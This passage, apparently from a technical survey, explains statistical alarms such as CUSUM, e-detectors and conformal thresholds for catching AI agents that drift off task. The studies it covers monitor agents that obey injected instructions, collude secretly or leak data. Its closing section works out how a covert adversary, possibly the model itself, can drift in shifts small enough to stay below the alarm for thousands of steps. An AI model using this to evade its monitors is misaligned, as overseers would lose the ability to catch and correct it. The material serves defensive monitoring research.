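Nobody knows the distributions of an agent's activations, so the monitor adds up a probe's scores instead. The natural score to use is the log-odds, which is the probe's weighted sum before it passes through the logistic function. Ordinary probe training pushes the log-odds towards the log-likelihood ratio that CUSUM uses, apart from a constant that depends on the mix of training examples. The monitor subtracts a reference value k from each score, usually halfway between the average score on task and the average score after a change, so that on-task steps lower the total and off-task steps raise it.

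How much speed an imperfect score costs is a question that Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, answers with what he calls the information rate. Let Y be the score minus k. The first step is to find the positive number ω for which e^(ωY) averages exactly 1 on on-task readings. A true log-likelihood ratio has this property with ω = 1, so ω works like an exchange rate that converts the score's units into nats. The information rate is

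I = ω × (average of Y after the change),

and the delay is roughly ln(average run length) / I. Itkin proves that I can never exceed D. The two are equal only when the score is the log-likelihood ratio, possibly multiplied by a constant or shifted by one.

When the scores are roughly normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ before and after the change, I = 2m²/σ², where m is half the gap between the two averages. Suppose a probe's log-odds average −3 on task and −1 after a change, with a standard deviation of 2. Then m = 1 and I = 0.5 nats per step, the same as for a shift of 1 in the earlier example. Multiplying every score by ten makes m = 10 and σ = 20, so I is still 0.5. The evidence builds up ten times as fast, but the noise is also ten times as large, so the threshold has to rise tenfold to keep the same average run length. Rescaling a probe's log-odds to recalibrate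 its confidence therefore cannot make the alarm faster.

A better probe can shorten the delay before an alarm. If two independent signals in the activations each shift by 1 when the agent drifts, together they carry 1 nat of information per step. A probe that reads only one of them gets 0.5 nats per step, so its alarm takes about twice as long. A linear probe can also miss a change entirely if drift makes the activations more variable without moving their average, because the average of any weighted sum of them then stays the same.

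A poorly placed reference value does more damage than a poor scale. In the earlier example, the probe's on-task average starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.001 per step as the context grows. If drifted steps average 0.6, the reference value k is the midpoint, 0.4. The on-task average passes k at step 200. After that, the total climbs even while the agent is on task, and CUSUM eventually raises a false alarm because it adds up the small baseline error just as it would add up evidence of drift.

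The same problem arises when k equals the on-task average, because the total then has no tendency to fall back towards zero. With a spread of 1, a threshold that gives an average run length of 10,000 steps at k = 0.5 gives only about 70 steps at k = 0. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts* uses k = 0 on standardised readings and reports better classification with k = −0.5, which makes the total tend to rise even on normal text. This can work for short prompts, but an agent that runs for hundreds of steps would eventually set off the alarm even if it stayed on task.

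### Correlated readings

The formulas so far assume that each reading is independent of the last, given whether the agent is on task. But an agent's successive activations depend on mostly the same context, so one unusual document can raise the score for many steps. CUSUM would count the document as new evidence at each of those steps.

Suppose on-task readings have a spread of 1 and neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.8, as in the stability check. A threshold of 7.4, which should give 10,000 steps between false alarms, then gives a few hundred at most.

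One remedy is to track how far each reading departs from what the recent readings predict. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that for language models the relevant change is often in a score's distribution given everything that came before it. In the example, the monitor would predict each reading as 0.8 times the previous one and accumulate the prediction errors, which are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.6. When the mean rises by 1, the first error rises by the full amount, but later errors rise by only 0.2, because the raised reading also raises the next prediction. After the first step, each reading adds about 0.06 nats of evidence instead of 0.5. The correction restores the average run length, but it also shows that the readings carried much less information than the same number of independent readings would have.

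Standard corrections for correlation between readings can overestimate the detection delay when the alarm is fast. In Itkin's study, neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94. The measured delay was 11.5 tokens, compared with predictions of 5.9 from the formula for independent readings and about 126 from the formula for correlated readings. The second formula assumes that detection takes much longer than the correlation lasts, but the correlation lasted about 22 tokens. An operator should therefore measure the average run length and the delay by replaying recorded runs, and use the formulas only to judge what is plausible.

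### A measured case: the onset of hallucination

Itkin's study measures both quantities on real language-model output. It concerns hallucination, in which a model states something its source material doesn't support, and it uses features of the text and the probabilities the model assigned to its words. It doesn't use activations or involve agents, but the problem has the same structure as detecting when an agent abandons its task, because a text is faithful to its source up to some token and then stops being faithful.

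The test data were 2,700 generated texts from RAGTruth, where human annotators had marked the hallucinated passages, and 943 of the texts contained at least one. Each token had 33 features, including a measure of whether the source material supported the text. In the training data, only about 0.4% of faithful tokens were followed by a hallucinated one, while 91% of hallucinated tokens were followed by another. Hallucinated passages were therefore about 11 tokens long on average, which makes it reasonable to treat the onset as a change point.

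Itkin estimated the divergence between faithful and hallucinated tokens at 3.5 nats. With an average of 100 tokens between false alarms, Lorden's bound gives a minimum detection delay of ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. A different estimate of the divergence gave 1.6 tokens. Both figures are optimistic because they were calculated as if neighbouring tokens were independent.

The detectors came nowhere near this. The table shows their results at an average run length of 100 tokens.

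| Detector | Onsets caught | Mean delay when caught (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 31% | 30.8 |
| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 40% | 17.9 |
| Recurrent network, threshold on its output | 30% | 13.4 |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 |

A recurrent network carries information from one token to the next, so it can learn to accumulate evidence by itself. The fastest detector combined such a network with an explicit CUSUM, but it missed 76% of the onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Quoting the delay without the detection rate would hide these misses, since a detector can look fast by catching only the easy cases.

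Even the 24% detection rate may be too generous. Itkin credits an alarm at any point after the onset, provided none came before it. Suppose an alarm sounds at random on 1% of tokens, and the onset is halfway through a text of 120 tokens. About 25% of the time, it would stay silent before the onset and sound afterwards, which would count as a detection. Its average delay in those cases would be about 26 tokens, against 11.5 for the recurrent network. The comparison is rough, because real false alarms tend to cluster in certain texts, but it suggests that the delay is better evidence of skill than the detection rate. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which applies CUSUM and other detectors to measurements of conversations, limits such chance detections by crediting an alarm only within 33 turns of the change.

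Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from a better score. The delay fell by 19.3 tokens, from 30.8 to 11.5. Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees cut 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the trees cut another 4.5. Switching from the trees to the recurrent network cut a further 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Itkin repeated the comparison with five random seeds and found a similar benefit from accumulation, about 3.4 tokens.

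This differs from the worked example, in which accumulation made the alarm 20 times faster, partly because that example required an average run length of 10,000 steps. At that length a single reading almost never provides enough evidence, whereas at 100 tokens the threshold is much lower. The recurrent network's scores were also strongly correlated, so adding them up contributed less new information than independent readings would have.

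The information rate explains much of the remaining gap. The recurrent network's score had a rate of 0.78 nats per token, less than a quarter of the estimated 3.5. Reshaping the score to match the observed frequency of hallucination raised the rate to only 0.87. Itkin then added a feature measuring how far five fresh samples from the model contradicted each sentence. He estimated that it contributed 0.83 nats of new information, but the retrained detector was no faster. Training the network to produce less variable scores on faithful text didn't help either, because the gap between faithful and hallucinated scores shrank in proportion.

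One reason is that the raw features changed more in their spread than in their average. The shift in the averages was only 0.40 nats, and this is the part a simple accumulated score uses. Itkin suggests that probes of internal states might provide features with a clearer shift in the average, but he did not test any. The high AUROCs of many activation probes make this plausible for drift, though they were measured by comparing separate examples and give little information about the first few steps after a change.

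### Token, tool call or second

How to interpret a monitor's delay depends on what its designer counts as one step. A monitor can take a reading at every token, before every tool call or at fixed intervals of time, so an average run length of 10,000 could be 10,000 tokens, 10,000 tool calls or 10,000 intervals.

Reading every token gives the earliest possible warning. Suppose an agent generates 500 tokens for each tool call. An average run length of 10,000 tool calls is then 5 million tokens, and the evidence required rises from ln(10,000) = 9.2 nats to ln(5,000,000) = 15.4 nats. The monitor needs only 67% more evidence and has 500 times as many readings to collect it from. Reading every token would therefore be far faster if the readings were independent, but neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the advantage is smaller and its size has to be measured.

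Counting in tool calls suits the alarm's purpose better than counting in tokens, because most of the damage an agent can do happens when a call runs. A delay of 300 tokens is harmless if the agent is still planning, but a delay of one tool call may be long enough for it to send a resignation letter. A sensible compromise is to combine the readings from many tokens into one score just before each call runs, so that the monitor can still stop that call. Both the average run length and the delay are then measured in calls.

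Seconds are the riskiest unit for setting how fast an alarm score decays, because the alarm then depends on how long the agent pauses between actions. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) tested a monitor that tracked a coding agent's errors and a simulated level of "frustration", not its activations. The frustration score rose when something went wrong and halved its distance from the baseline every 150 seconds. Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs, changing the pauses between actions but not the agent's behaviour. With pauses of a second or less, the score crossed the threshold in every run and stayed there, so the alarm was effectively always on. With pauses of 60 seconds it crossed in one run, and with 150 seconds or more it never did.

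The time between actions varies enough among real agents to matter. In five short runs with a small, fast model, Modgil measured a median of 1.53 seconds between actions, but an agent that waits for a person's approval can pause for minutes. A CUSUM that counted actions instead of seconds gave identical alarms at every speed.

Those alarms were consistent but not useful. The CUSUM sounded about 26 times in a typical run, and the runs were only 25 to 59 actions long. Its reference value was 0.10 errors per action, while the actual error rates ranged from 0.09 to 0.64, so in most runs the total kept climbing. Modgil also tested an alarm that sounds when a score first crosses the threshold and cannot sound again until the score has fallen well below it. It sounded zero to three times per run. A monitor that keeps running after an alarm needs either a rule like this or a reset to zero. Even then,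 as *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out, a guarantee on the average run length covers only the first false alarm and does not limit how many follow after restarts.

The choice of step also determines which changes a monitor can find. Xie treats each completed interaction with a deployed system as one step, which works well for finding shifts across many users, such as a rise in refusals after a model update. A monitor that works this way would record the whole email run as a single reading, so it could not raise an alarm partway through.

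### What agent studies have measured

A search found no studies that report both an average run length and a detection delay for a monitor reading an agent's activations. Several studies come close, but each lacks at least one part of the measurement.

The nearest work is on detecting cyber misuse, not task drift. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small recurrent network trained to read a model's activations at every token of long agent runs. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation runs, the network detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test runs. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had about a million tokens. The paper reports when the first alert comes relative to the first harmful passage, but it counts false alarms per run and gives no average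 run length.

The training labels affect how quickly a detector can raise an alarm. Alfano and colleagues compared labelling each request, action or explanation separately with giving the whole run one label. Separate labels made the network better at locating harm within a run, while whole-run labels made it better at deciding whether a run contained any harm. A team that wants a short delay should therefore label the steps, even if the detector becomes slightly worse at judging whole runs.

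*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to scores from activations, but in chat conversations where a user gradually talks a model into giving harmful answers. Each turn is one step. Across three benchmarks, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, with false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. On one benchmark, removing CUSUM moved the alarm from 1.11 to 1.49 turns before compliance, but raised the false-alarm rate from 7.9% to 13.8%. Because both changed, the test does not show which version would warn earlier at the same false-alarm rate.

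Yan and colleagues also set the reference value at the average score of harmless conversations, so the total does not tend to fall during those conversations. This is tolerable in their main benchmark, where conversations last about five turns, but it would be a serious fault in an agent run of several hundred steps.

Ruan and colleagues monitor agents' activations to stop runs that are likely to fail. They calibrate the whole sequence of decisions together to meet a target for the share of successful runs that the monitor lets finish, but they define no change point from which to measure a delay. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests activation monitors as alarms but states that its analysis does not simulate a controller that stops at its first alarm.

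Studies of agents' visible behaviour provide better evidence on timing. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) used records such as the text of each step, the tools called and the time taken. One monitor learned to predict the next step of a healthy run and accumulated its prediction errors with CUSUM, while a simpler one did not accumulate evidence across steps. Across 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures, the CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than the simpler monitor's when at most three steps remained after the failure began, and 40 points higher when at least nine remained. This pattern fits the theory, although accumulation may not explain the whole gap because the two monitors used different scores.

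Many runs may end too soon for accumulation to help. Dubey tested the monitors on 771 failed runs from an outside collection. Of these, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and neither monitor detected any of them. Only 6.9% continued for at least nine steps after the first error. The CUSUM monitor caught 51% of those, and the simpler monitor caught 17%. On Dubey's own data, the main monitor caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of five sets of runs, but it missed slow ones.

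In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) applied CUSUM to the behaviour of an agent that operates a desktop computer. The alarm caught 42.3% of failures, a median of 31 steps before the run ended, and sounded in 6.6% of successful runs. Thirty-one steps is enough time to intervene, but they are counted back from the end of the run, so the alarm could have come one step after the first error or 50.

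Teams that run the stability check on a task probe already have the recordings needed to measure the average run length and the delay. The average run length is the total number of steps in the confirmed on-task runs divided by the number of alarms, with the running total reset after each alarm and at the start of each run. The delay can be measured on the redirected copies, since the operator knows the step at which each agent began to follow the new task. The main obstacle is the amount of on-task work required. At an average run length of 10,000 steps, seeing even ten false alarms takes about 100,000 on-task steps, or 2,500 runs as long as the email example.

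## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

The average run length counts steps, but false alarms burden operators mainly when they stop a run or a reviewer has to read it. The more useful measure is therefore usually the share of on-task runs with at least one alarm.

### From a rate per reading to a rate per run

The false-alarm rate per reading does not determine the rate per run. If each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, a run of ten readings has no false alarms with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about 40% of on-task runs set off the alarm. With 20 readings, 64% do. Correlation between readings usually makes the increase smaller. Gao points out that the rate for a run of n readings can range from the rate per reading, if the alarms always coincide, to n times that rate, if they never do.

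An average run length converts more easily. If false alarms arrive at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in n steps is

1 − e^(−n / average run length).

Keeping the chance of a false alarm to 1% over a 200-step run requires an average run length (the mean number of steps before a false alarm) of about 20,000 steps. An average run length of 10,000 steps gives a 2% chance for a 200-step run and 0.4% for the 40-step email run. If the probe's scores climb as the context grows, false alarms will cluster late in long runs, and the formula will underestimate the chance of a false alarm in those runs.

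*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) shows the gap between the two rates with an activation probe meant to detect when an agent gives in and leaks information. In episodes where the agent refused, few calls set off the alarm, but a sizeable share of those episodes had at least one alarm. Even a threshold set per episode on the training data produced alarms in 29% of the test episodes where the agent refused, for the model Qwen3-32B.

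Requiring several high readings in a row suppresses isolated false alarms, which allows a lower threshold. But *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) found that requiring 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens did not make the alarm come earlier when the false-alarm rate was held at 5%. The lower threshold flagged more tokens, but the alarm had to wait for the full run of tokens.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which runs count as normal. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested monitors for secret collusion among agents, and included agents that were told to collude but refused. Their version of one published detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. A test with only uninstructed agents as the normal cases would have missed these false alarms. A drift monitor needs a similar control, because TaskTracker's distances were about the same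 whether the model obeyed an injected instruction or refused it. If the calibration runs contain no injections, the operator can't measure how often the alarm sounds when the agent reads an injection and carries on with its task.

### How many alarms are real

When drift is rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor looks accurate. Suppose the agent leaves its task in 1 run in 1,000, and the monitor detects 70% of these runs and falsely flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 contain drift, and the monitor catches 70 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 on-task runs. Only 70 of the 1,069 alarms, about 6.5%, are real.

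Improving detection would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, which would be only 9% even if the monitor caught every drifted run. To make half of the alarms real at a 70% detection rate, the operator would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.07% of on-task runs.

Reviewers may not save time by checking the highest-scoring alarms first. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that true and false alarms from agent safety monitors often had similar scores, so sorting by score left them mixed together.

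The share of alarms that are real depends on where the monitor runs. If drift occurs in 1 run in 20 among agents that read email from strangers, 79% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. An operator can therefore use a lower threshold for those agents than for agents that read only the company's own files.

### Calibrating on the highest score of each run

A run sets off an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. To control the false-alarm rate per run, an operator can replay recorded on-task runs, keep only the highest score from each, and set the threshold from those numbers. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for agents that call tools or reason step by step. The score can be a single probe reading or an accumulated total such as CUSUM. The method works however the readings within a run depend on one another, because each run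 contributes only one number.

The method requires a minimum number of runs. Suppose the operator wants at most 5% of on-task runs to set off the alarm, and sets the threshold at the highest score in n independent runs. That threshold is too low only if all n runs missed the top 5% of the distribution. Each run misses it with probability 0.95, so all of them do with probability 0.95^n. For 95% confidence in the threshold, this probability must be at most 0.05, which gives

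n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4,

or 59 runs. For a limit of 1%, the denominator becomes ln(0.99) and the minimum is 299 runs.

A weaker guarantee needs fewer. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use conformal risk control, which limits the false-alarm rate on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. It accepts a threshold if

(calibration runs with an alarm + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

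If many teams calibrated this way, their true false-alarm rates would average at most 5%, but some could be much higher. With the 95% guarantee, at most one team in 20 would exceed the limit. The table compares the minimum number of on-task runs.

| Limit on false alarms per run | Guarantee on average | Guarantee with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
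| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

A threshold set from the minimum number of runs may work poorly. With 59 runs, the threshold is the highest score, so a single unusual run can set it too high to detect most real drift. More runs allow a lower threshold. With 100 runs and a limit of 5%, the operator can use the second-highest score for 95% confidence, or the fifth-highest for the guarantee on average. In the base-rate example, certifying a limit of 0.07% with 95% confidence would take about 4,300 runs.

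The runs must also be independent. Fifty-nine steps from one run do not count as 59 cases, and neither do 59 attempts at the same task, because a probe that errs on a task once will probably err on it again.

A score with only a few possible values can leave no usable threshold. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes monitors that read agents' text records, not their activations, and sort them into a small number of risk states. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, 25 of 48 monitors raised no alarm on any test run. Successful calibration runs had reached the highest-risk state so often that meeting the limit meant setting the threshold above that state's score. On another benchmark, one version detected 83.7% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.8%, so the method can work when the scores separate the runs more finely.

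### Activation probes in four settings

Gao (October 2026) applied the 95% guarantee to activation probes in four settings. To pass, a setting needed a detection rate of at least 80% at false-alarm limits of both 5% and 10%, and a false-alarm rate on new data that stayed within the limit. None of the four settings met these requirements.

The table gives the results of the main activation probe in each setting. Two of the settings do not involve agents. In Models Under Pressure, the probe identifies high-stakes inputs. In LASR, a collection of requests, it predicts before Llama-3.2-3B writes anything whether the model will refuse. In AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, it predicts whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent will carry out an injected instruction it has just read. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts before each action whether a browser agent will fail its task in a customer-management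 program.

| Setting | Calibration cases without the target event | AUROC | False alarms and detections, 5% limit | False alarms and detections, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% and 50.0% | 2.0% and 64.6% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% and 71.9% | 8.7% and 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0% and 5.3% | 18.7% and 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

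AgentDojo is the closest of the four to task drift. Gao ran the agent ten times on each security case and read its activations once per attempt, at the first request to the model after the poisoned tool result. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt crossed the threshold, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt (one that carried out the injected instruction) crossed it. Of the 82 test cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, so 31 had both.

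A secondary probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92. This was computed on individual attempts, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.803 in the table, which was computed on whole cases. The probe caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit and four at 10%. The threshold depends on the highest-scoring safe cases, and each case's score is the highest of up to ten attempts, so a small group of safe cases was enough to raise the threshold above the scores of all or most of the unsafe cases.

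At the 10% limit, by contrast, the main probe raised too many false alarms, flagging 14 of the 75 safe cases (18.7%). A monitor that combined the probe with features of the text flagged 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred only about 0.2% of the time. The test tasks must therefore have differed from the calibration tasks in a way that raised the scores. The alarms were also unevenly spread, with all the correct detections at the 5% limit coming from the simulated Slack workspace.

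The number of attempts per case also changed the results. When Gao repeated the analysis with a single attempt per case, only four of the ten repetitions had enough calibration cases for a 5% threshold. At 10%, the combined monitor's detection rate ranged from zero to 96% depending on the attempt used. An operator whose agent attempts each task once should not rely on a threshold calibrated on ten attempts per task.

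ST-WebAgentBench provided 23 independent calibration cases, but a 10% limit requires 29 and a 5% limit requires 59. With too few cases, Gao's procedure sets the threshold at infinity, so the false-alarm rate is zero only because the monitor never raises an alarm.

The probes did better in the other two settings. They stayed within both false-alarm limits, and adding them to a text-based monitor raised its detection rate at the 5% limit by 26 percentage points in Models Under Pressure and 11 in LASR. Of the 969 LASR test requests, 207 also appeared in the training data. On the other 762, the probe still detected 70.7% of refusals with 1.8% false alarms.

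Gao also trained a LASR probe specifically to rank requests well where the false-alarm rate is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it detected more refusals (81.1%, up from 77.8%) and raised fewer false alarms (6.7%, down from 8.7%), so the probe with the higher AUROC was the worse alarm at that limit. The result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data. A similar probe aimed at the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

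The AgentDojo result shows that even a correctly calculated threshold does not guarantee a working alarm, but Gao does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general. The two agent studies each used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo included only one type of attack. Both fell just short of their planned number of test cases, with 38 unsafe cases instead of 40 in AgentDojo and 28 safe ones instead of 29 in ST-WebAgentBench. The four settings are not a random sample of uses, and Gao did not measure the cost of reviewing a false alarm.

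### When new tasks differ from the calibration tasks

The calibration guarantee covers only new runs from the same distribution as the recorded ones. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested this with a monitor based on text similarity. The calibrated thresholds flagged none of 192 legitimate calibration replies for either of two models. On legitimate tasks with new templates and source formats, the same thresholds flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the model with the 7.8% rate, raising the threshold to the calibrated level had also cut detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

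Mohsin and Rahman found that a conformal false-alarm guarantee on agents' activation scores no longer held when they worded the prompts differently. A new tool, customer or system prompt could also invalidate a drift monitor's guarantee. An operator can estimate this risk by leaving one type of task at a time out of the calibration set and measuring the false-alarm rate on that type. If the rate triples, the operator has little reason to expect the certified limit to hold for the next new type of task.

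Run length also matters. A 400-step run has more chances to produce a high score than the 40-step runs in a calibration set, so the false-alarm rate for runs of that length can exceed the limit even with the same agent and tools.

### Guarantees that hold however long the monitor watches

Some alarms have a false-alarm guarantee that holds however long the run is. They are based on a betting game in which the monitor bets against the claim that the agent is still on task. Take the probe that reads "high" on 10% of on-task steps and 50% of drifted ones. The monitor starts with one unit of wealth, multiplies it by 0.5/0.1 = 5 after a high reading, and multiplies it by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 after a low one. While the agent is on task, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) = 1, so the monitor's wealth stays the same on average. Statisticians call wealth from such a game a test martingale.

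By Ville's inequality, a player who starts a fair game with 1 unit has a probability of at most α of reaching 1/α units, however long the game continues. If the chance of reaching 100 units were more than 1%, a player could stop there and take home more than 1 unit on average, which a fair game does not allow. An alarm set at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding in an on-task run.

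The drawback is that a single game loses wealth while the agent stays on task, which delays the alarm if the agent drifts later. In this example, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.37 per on-task step and rises by 0.51 per drifted step. If the agent drifts from the start, the wealth reaches the alarm threshold of 100 in about 9 steps. If it drifts at step 17, the wealth has already fallen to about 0.003, and the alarm comes about 21 steps after the drift begins. After 200 on-task steps, the delay would be about 150 steps.

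Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new game with a fresh unit at every step and adding up the wealth of all the games. If L is the multiplier for the latest reading, the total is

M(t) = (1 + M(t−1)) × L(t), starting from M(0) = 0.

An e-detector is any such total whose expected value, whenever the monitor stops, is at most the expected number of steps. This holds here because the games are fair and each step adds one unit. If the alarm sounds when M reaches 10,000, the expected number of steps before a false alarm is therefore at least 10,000. In general, a threshold of 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α, without calibration runs. Taking the largest game instead of the sum gives a version of CUSUM. When both rules use this threshold, Shin and colleagues recommend the sum, because the sum is never smaller than the largest game and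 so never raises the alarm later.

A guaranteed average run length still does not limit the chance of a false alarm in one run. To limit that chance, the monitor must divide one unit of starting wealth among all the games. If no run exceeds 200 steps, each game can start with 1/200 of a unit, and an alarm at 100 units of total wealth then limits false alarms to 1% of runs. This is the same as a threshold of 20,000 on the undivided total, so the average run length of 20,000 steps that began this calculation as a rough figure becomes a guarantee. The delay is about ln(20,000)/0.51, or 19 steps, wherever in the run the change occurs. If runs have no maximum length, later games must start with ever smaller shares, and Shin and colleagues show that the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the step at which the change occurs.

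The monitor can bet without knowing the exact distribution of a probe's scores. Suppose the score x lies between 0 and 1, and its expected value while the agent is on task is never above 0.2, whatever happened earlier. The monitor can multiply its wealth by 1 + 2(x − 0.2), so a score of 0.6 raises it by 80% and a score of 0.1 reduces it by 20%. While the agent is on task, this bet never raises the monitor's expected wealth, whatever the shape of the distribution. Shin and colleagues used this approach to detect when a basketball team had improved. They set a limit of 80 points on the margin of any game and a ceiling on the team's average margin before the change.

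Agent runs can violate the "whatever came before" condition. If one unusual document raises the score for 20 steps, then after the first of those steps, the expected score for the next is well above 0.2. The monitor's bets then make money even though the agent is still on task, and the guarantee fails. A score that rises slowly as the context grows has the same effect.

### Learning what to bet on

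Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues' *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (October 2026) extended e-detectors to cases where the normal average is unknown and the kind of change is hard to predict. Before each observation, the monitor uses the earlier ones to guess when a change occurred and trains a classifier to recognise it. It then bets on the difference between the classifier's score for the new observation and its average score on a fixed calibration set. The classifier cannot use the new observation or the calibration set, so it cannot adapt the bet to either.

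Because the average is estimated, the guarantee is approximate and becomes exact only as the calibration set grows. In simulations, 30 calibration observations were enough to keep the average run length at or above its target. With 10 observations, it fell below the longest target, 10,000. On restaurant reviews, bird photographs and edited clinical notes, monitors that learned the change generally detected it sooner than those that used a fixed score.

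Zhou and colleagues did not test their method on activations or agents, and its assumptions fit poorly within a single run. The method assumes that the observations are independent and that the calibration set is an independent sample from the same distribution. An agent's readings are correlated, and their distribution can change during the run, so both assumptions may fail. The monitor also has to collect data before it starts betting, which took 30 observations in three of the experiments and 75 in the fourth. In the email run, the agent would have sent the tax documents before the first bet. The method is better suited to a stream like the one Xie describes, with one reading per completed run, because runs for different users are closer to independent.

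*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies betting to individual runs of a coding agent. It requires only that runs of the same kind be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and allows them to depend on one another. The monitor bets on simple rules about the agent's visible behaviour, such as a repeated action combined with a failed tool call. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, it reduced token use by 34.5% and raised the share of delivered results that were correct from 18.3% to 21.6%. Its false-alarm rate was 13.6%. These percentages are consistent with a test in which the monitor stopped 3 of 22 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be much lower or higher.

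### Accumulated evidence or a single threshold

In practice, the bets must use estimated probabilities, and errors in the estimates can break Ville's guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate how much more likely a run's scores were among failing runs than among successful ones. With these estimates, the theoretical threshold produced more false alarms than the limit allowed on two of three main datasets. To correct this, they treat the estimated wealth as an ordinary score and calibrate the threshold on its highest value in each successful run.

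With false alarms limited to 40% of successful runs, accumulating scores detected 78% of failing runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, and raised false alarms in 31% of successful ones. The same calibration applied to single scores detected 36% of failing runs, with false alarms in 12% of successful ones. The calibration kept both methods within the limit, but only accumulation used most of the false alarms it allowed.

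Schirmer and colleagues got a better result with the simple threshold. On mathematics problems, the accumulating monitors caught more of the wrong answers, but thresholds on single scores raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. Part of this difference in timing may arise because the researchers averaged the delay only over the wrong answers that each monitor caught, which favours a monitor that misses the difficult ones. They also acknowledge as a limitation that a single threshold ignores any systematic change in the scores from step to step.

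The quality of the score mattered more than the choice between these rules. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced an external model's assessment of each step with the token probabilities of the model that wrote the answer, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of around 30%. Neither study used activations, and both predicted wrong answers rather than abandoned tasks.

A drift monitor can still use the same combination. The operator runs CUSUM on the probe's scores in each recorded on-task run and sets the threshold from the highest total in each run. Correlated readings then raise the threshold instead of invalidating the guarantee. To limit false alarms to 1% of on-task runs with 95% confidence, the operator needs at least 299 independent runs. The runs need to include long ones and ones in which the agent read an injected instruction and ignored it.

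## Detecting an agent that drifts slowly to avoid the alarm

An alarm threshold that rarely interrupts an agent that is on task also lets some drift through. A drifting agent may stay below the threshold by accident, as when a long history gradually pulls it towards another goal, or because an adversary is trying to avoid the alarm. The adversary may be a person who feeds the agent text throughout a long job, or the model itself. An operator cannot foresee every such attempt but can calculate the worst case, the most drift that can build up on average before the alarm goes off.

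### How much drift an alarm can let through

The delays calculated so far apply to shifts of a fixed size. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) studies an adversary who knows the average run length and chooses a smaller shift when the operator demands fewer false alarms. The detector applies CUSUM to a continuous noisy signal, and the shift stays the same size once it begins.

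The delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length when the shift is fixed, but in proportion to the average run length against this adversary. If the shift is 1/√(average run length) standard deviations, the delay is 56% of the average run length. With an average of 10,000 steps between false alarms, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations gives a delay of about 5,600 steps. For even smaller shifts, the delay approaches the full 10,000 steps, so the alarm sounds at about the time a false alarm would have occurred anyway.

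This is because such readings carry almost no evidence. A shift of 0.01 gives 0.00005 nats per step, or 0.5 nats over 10,000 steps, which favours a change by odds of less than two to one. On-task readings often produce that much by chance. Lorden's formula, ln(10,000)/D, does not apply to shifts this small. It would put the delay at 184,000 steps, but the alarm sounds every 10,000 steps even when nothing has changed.

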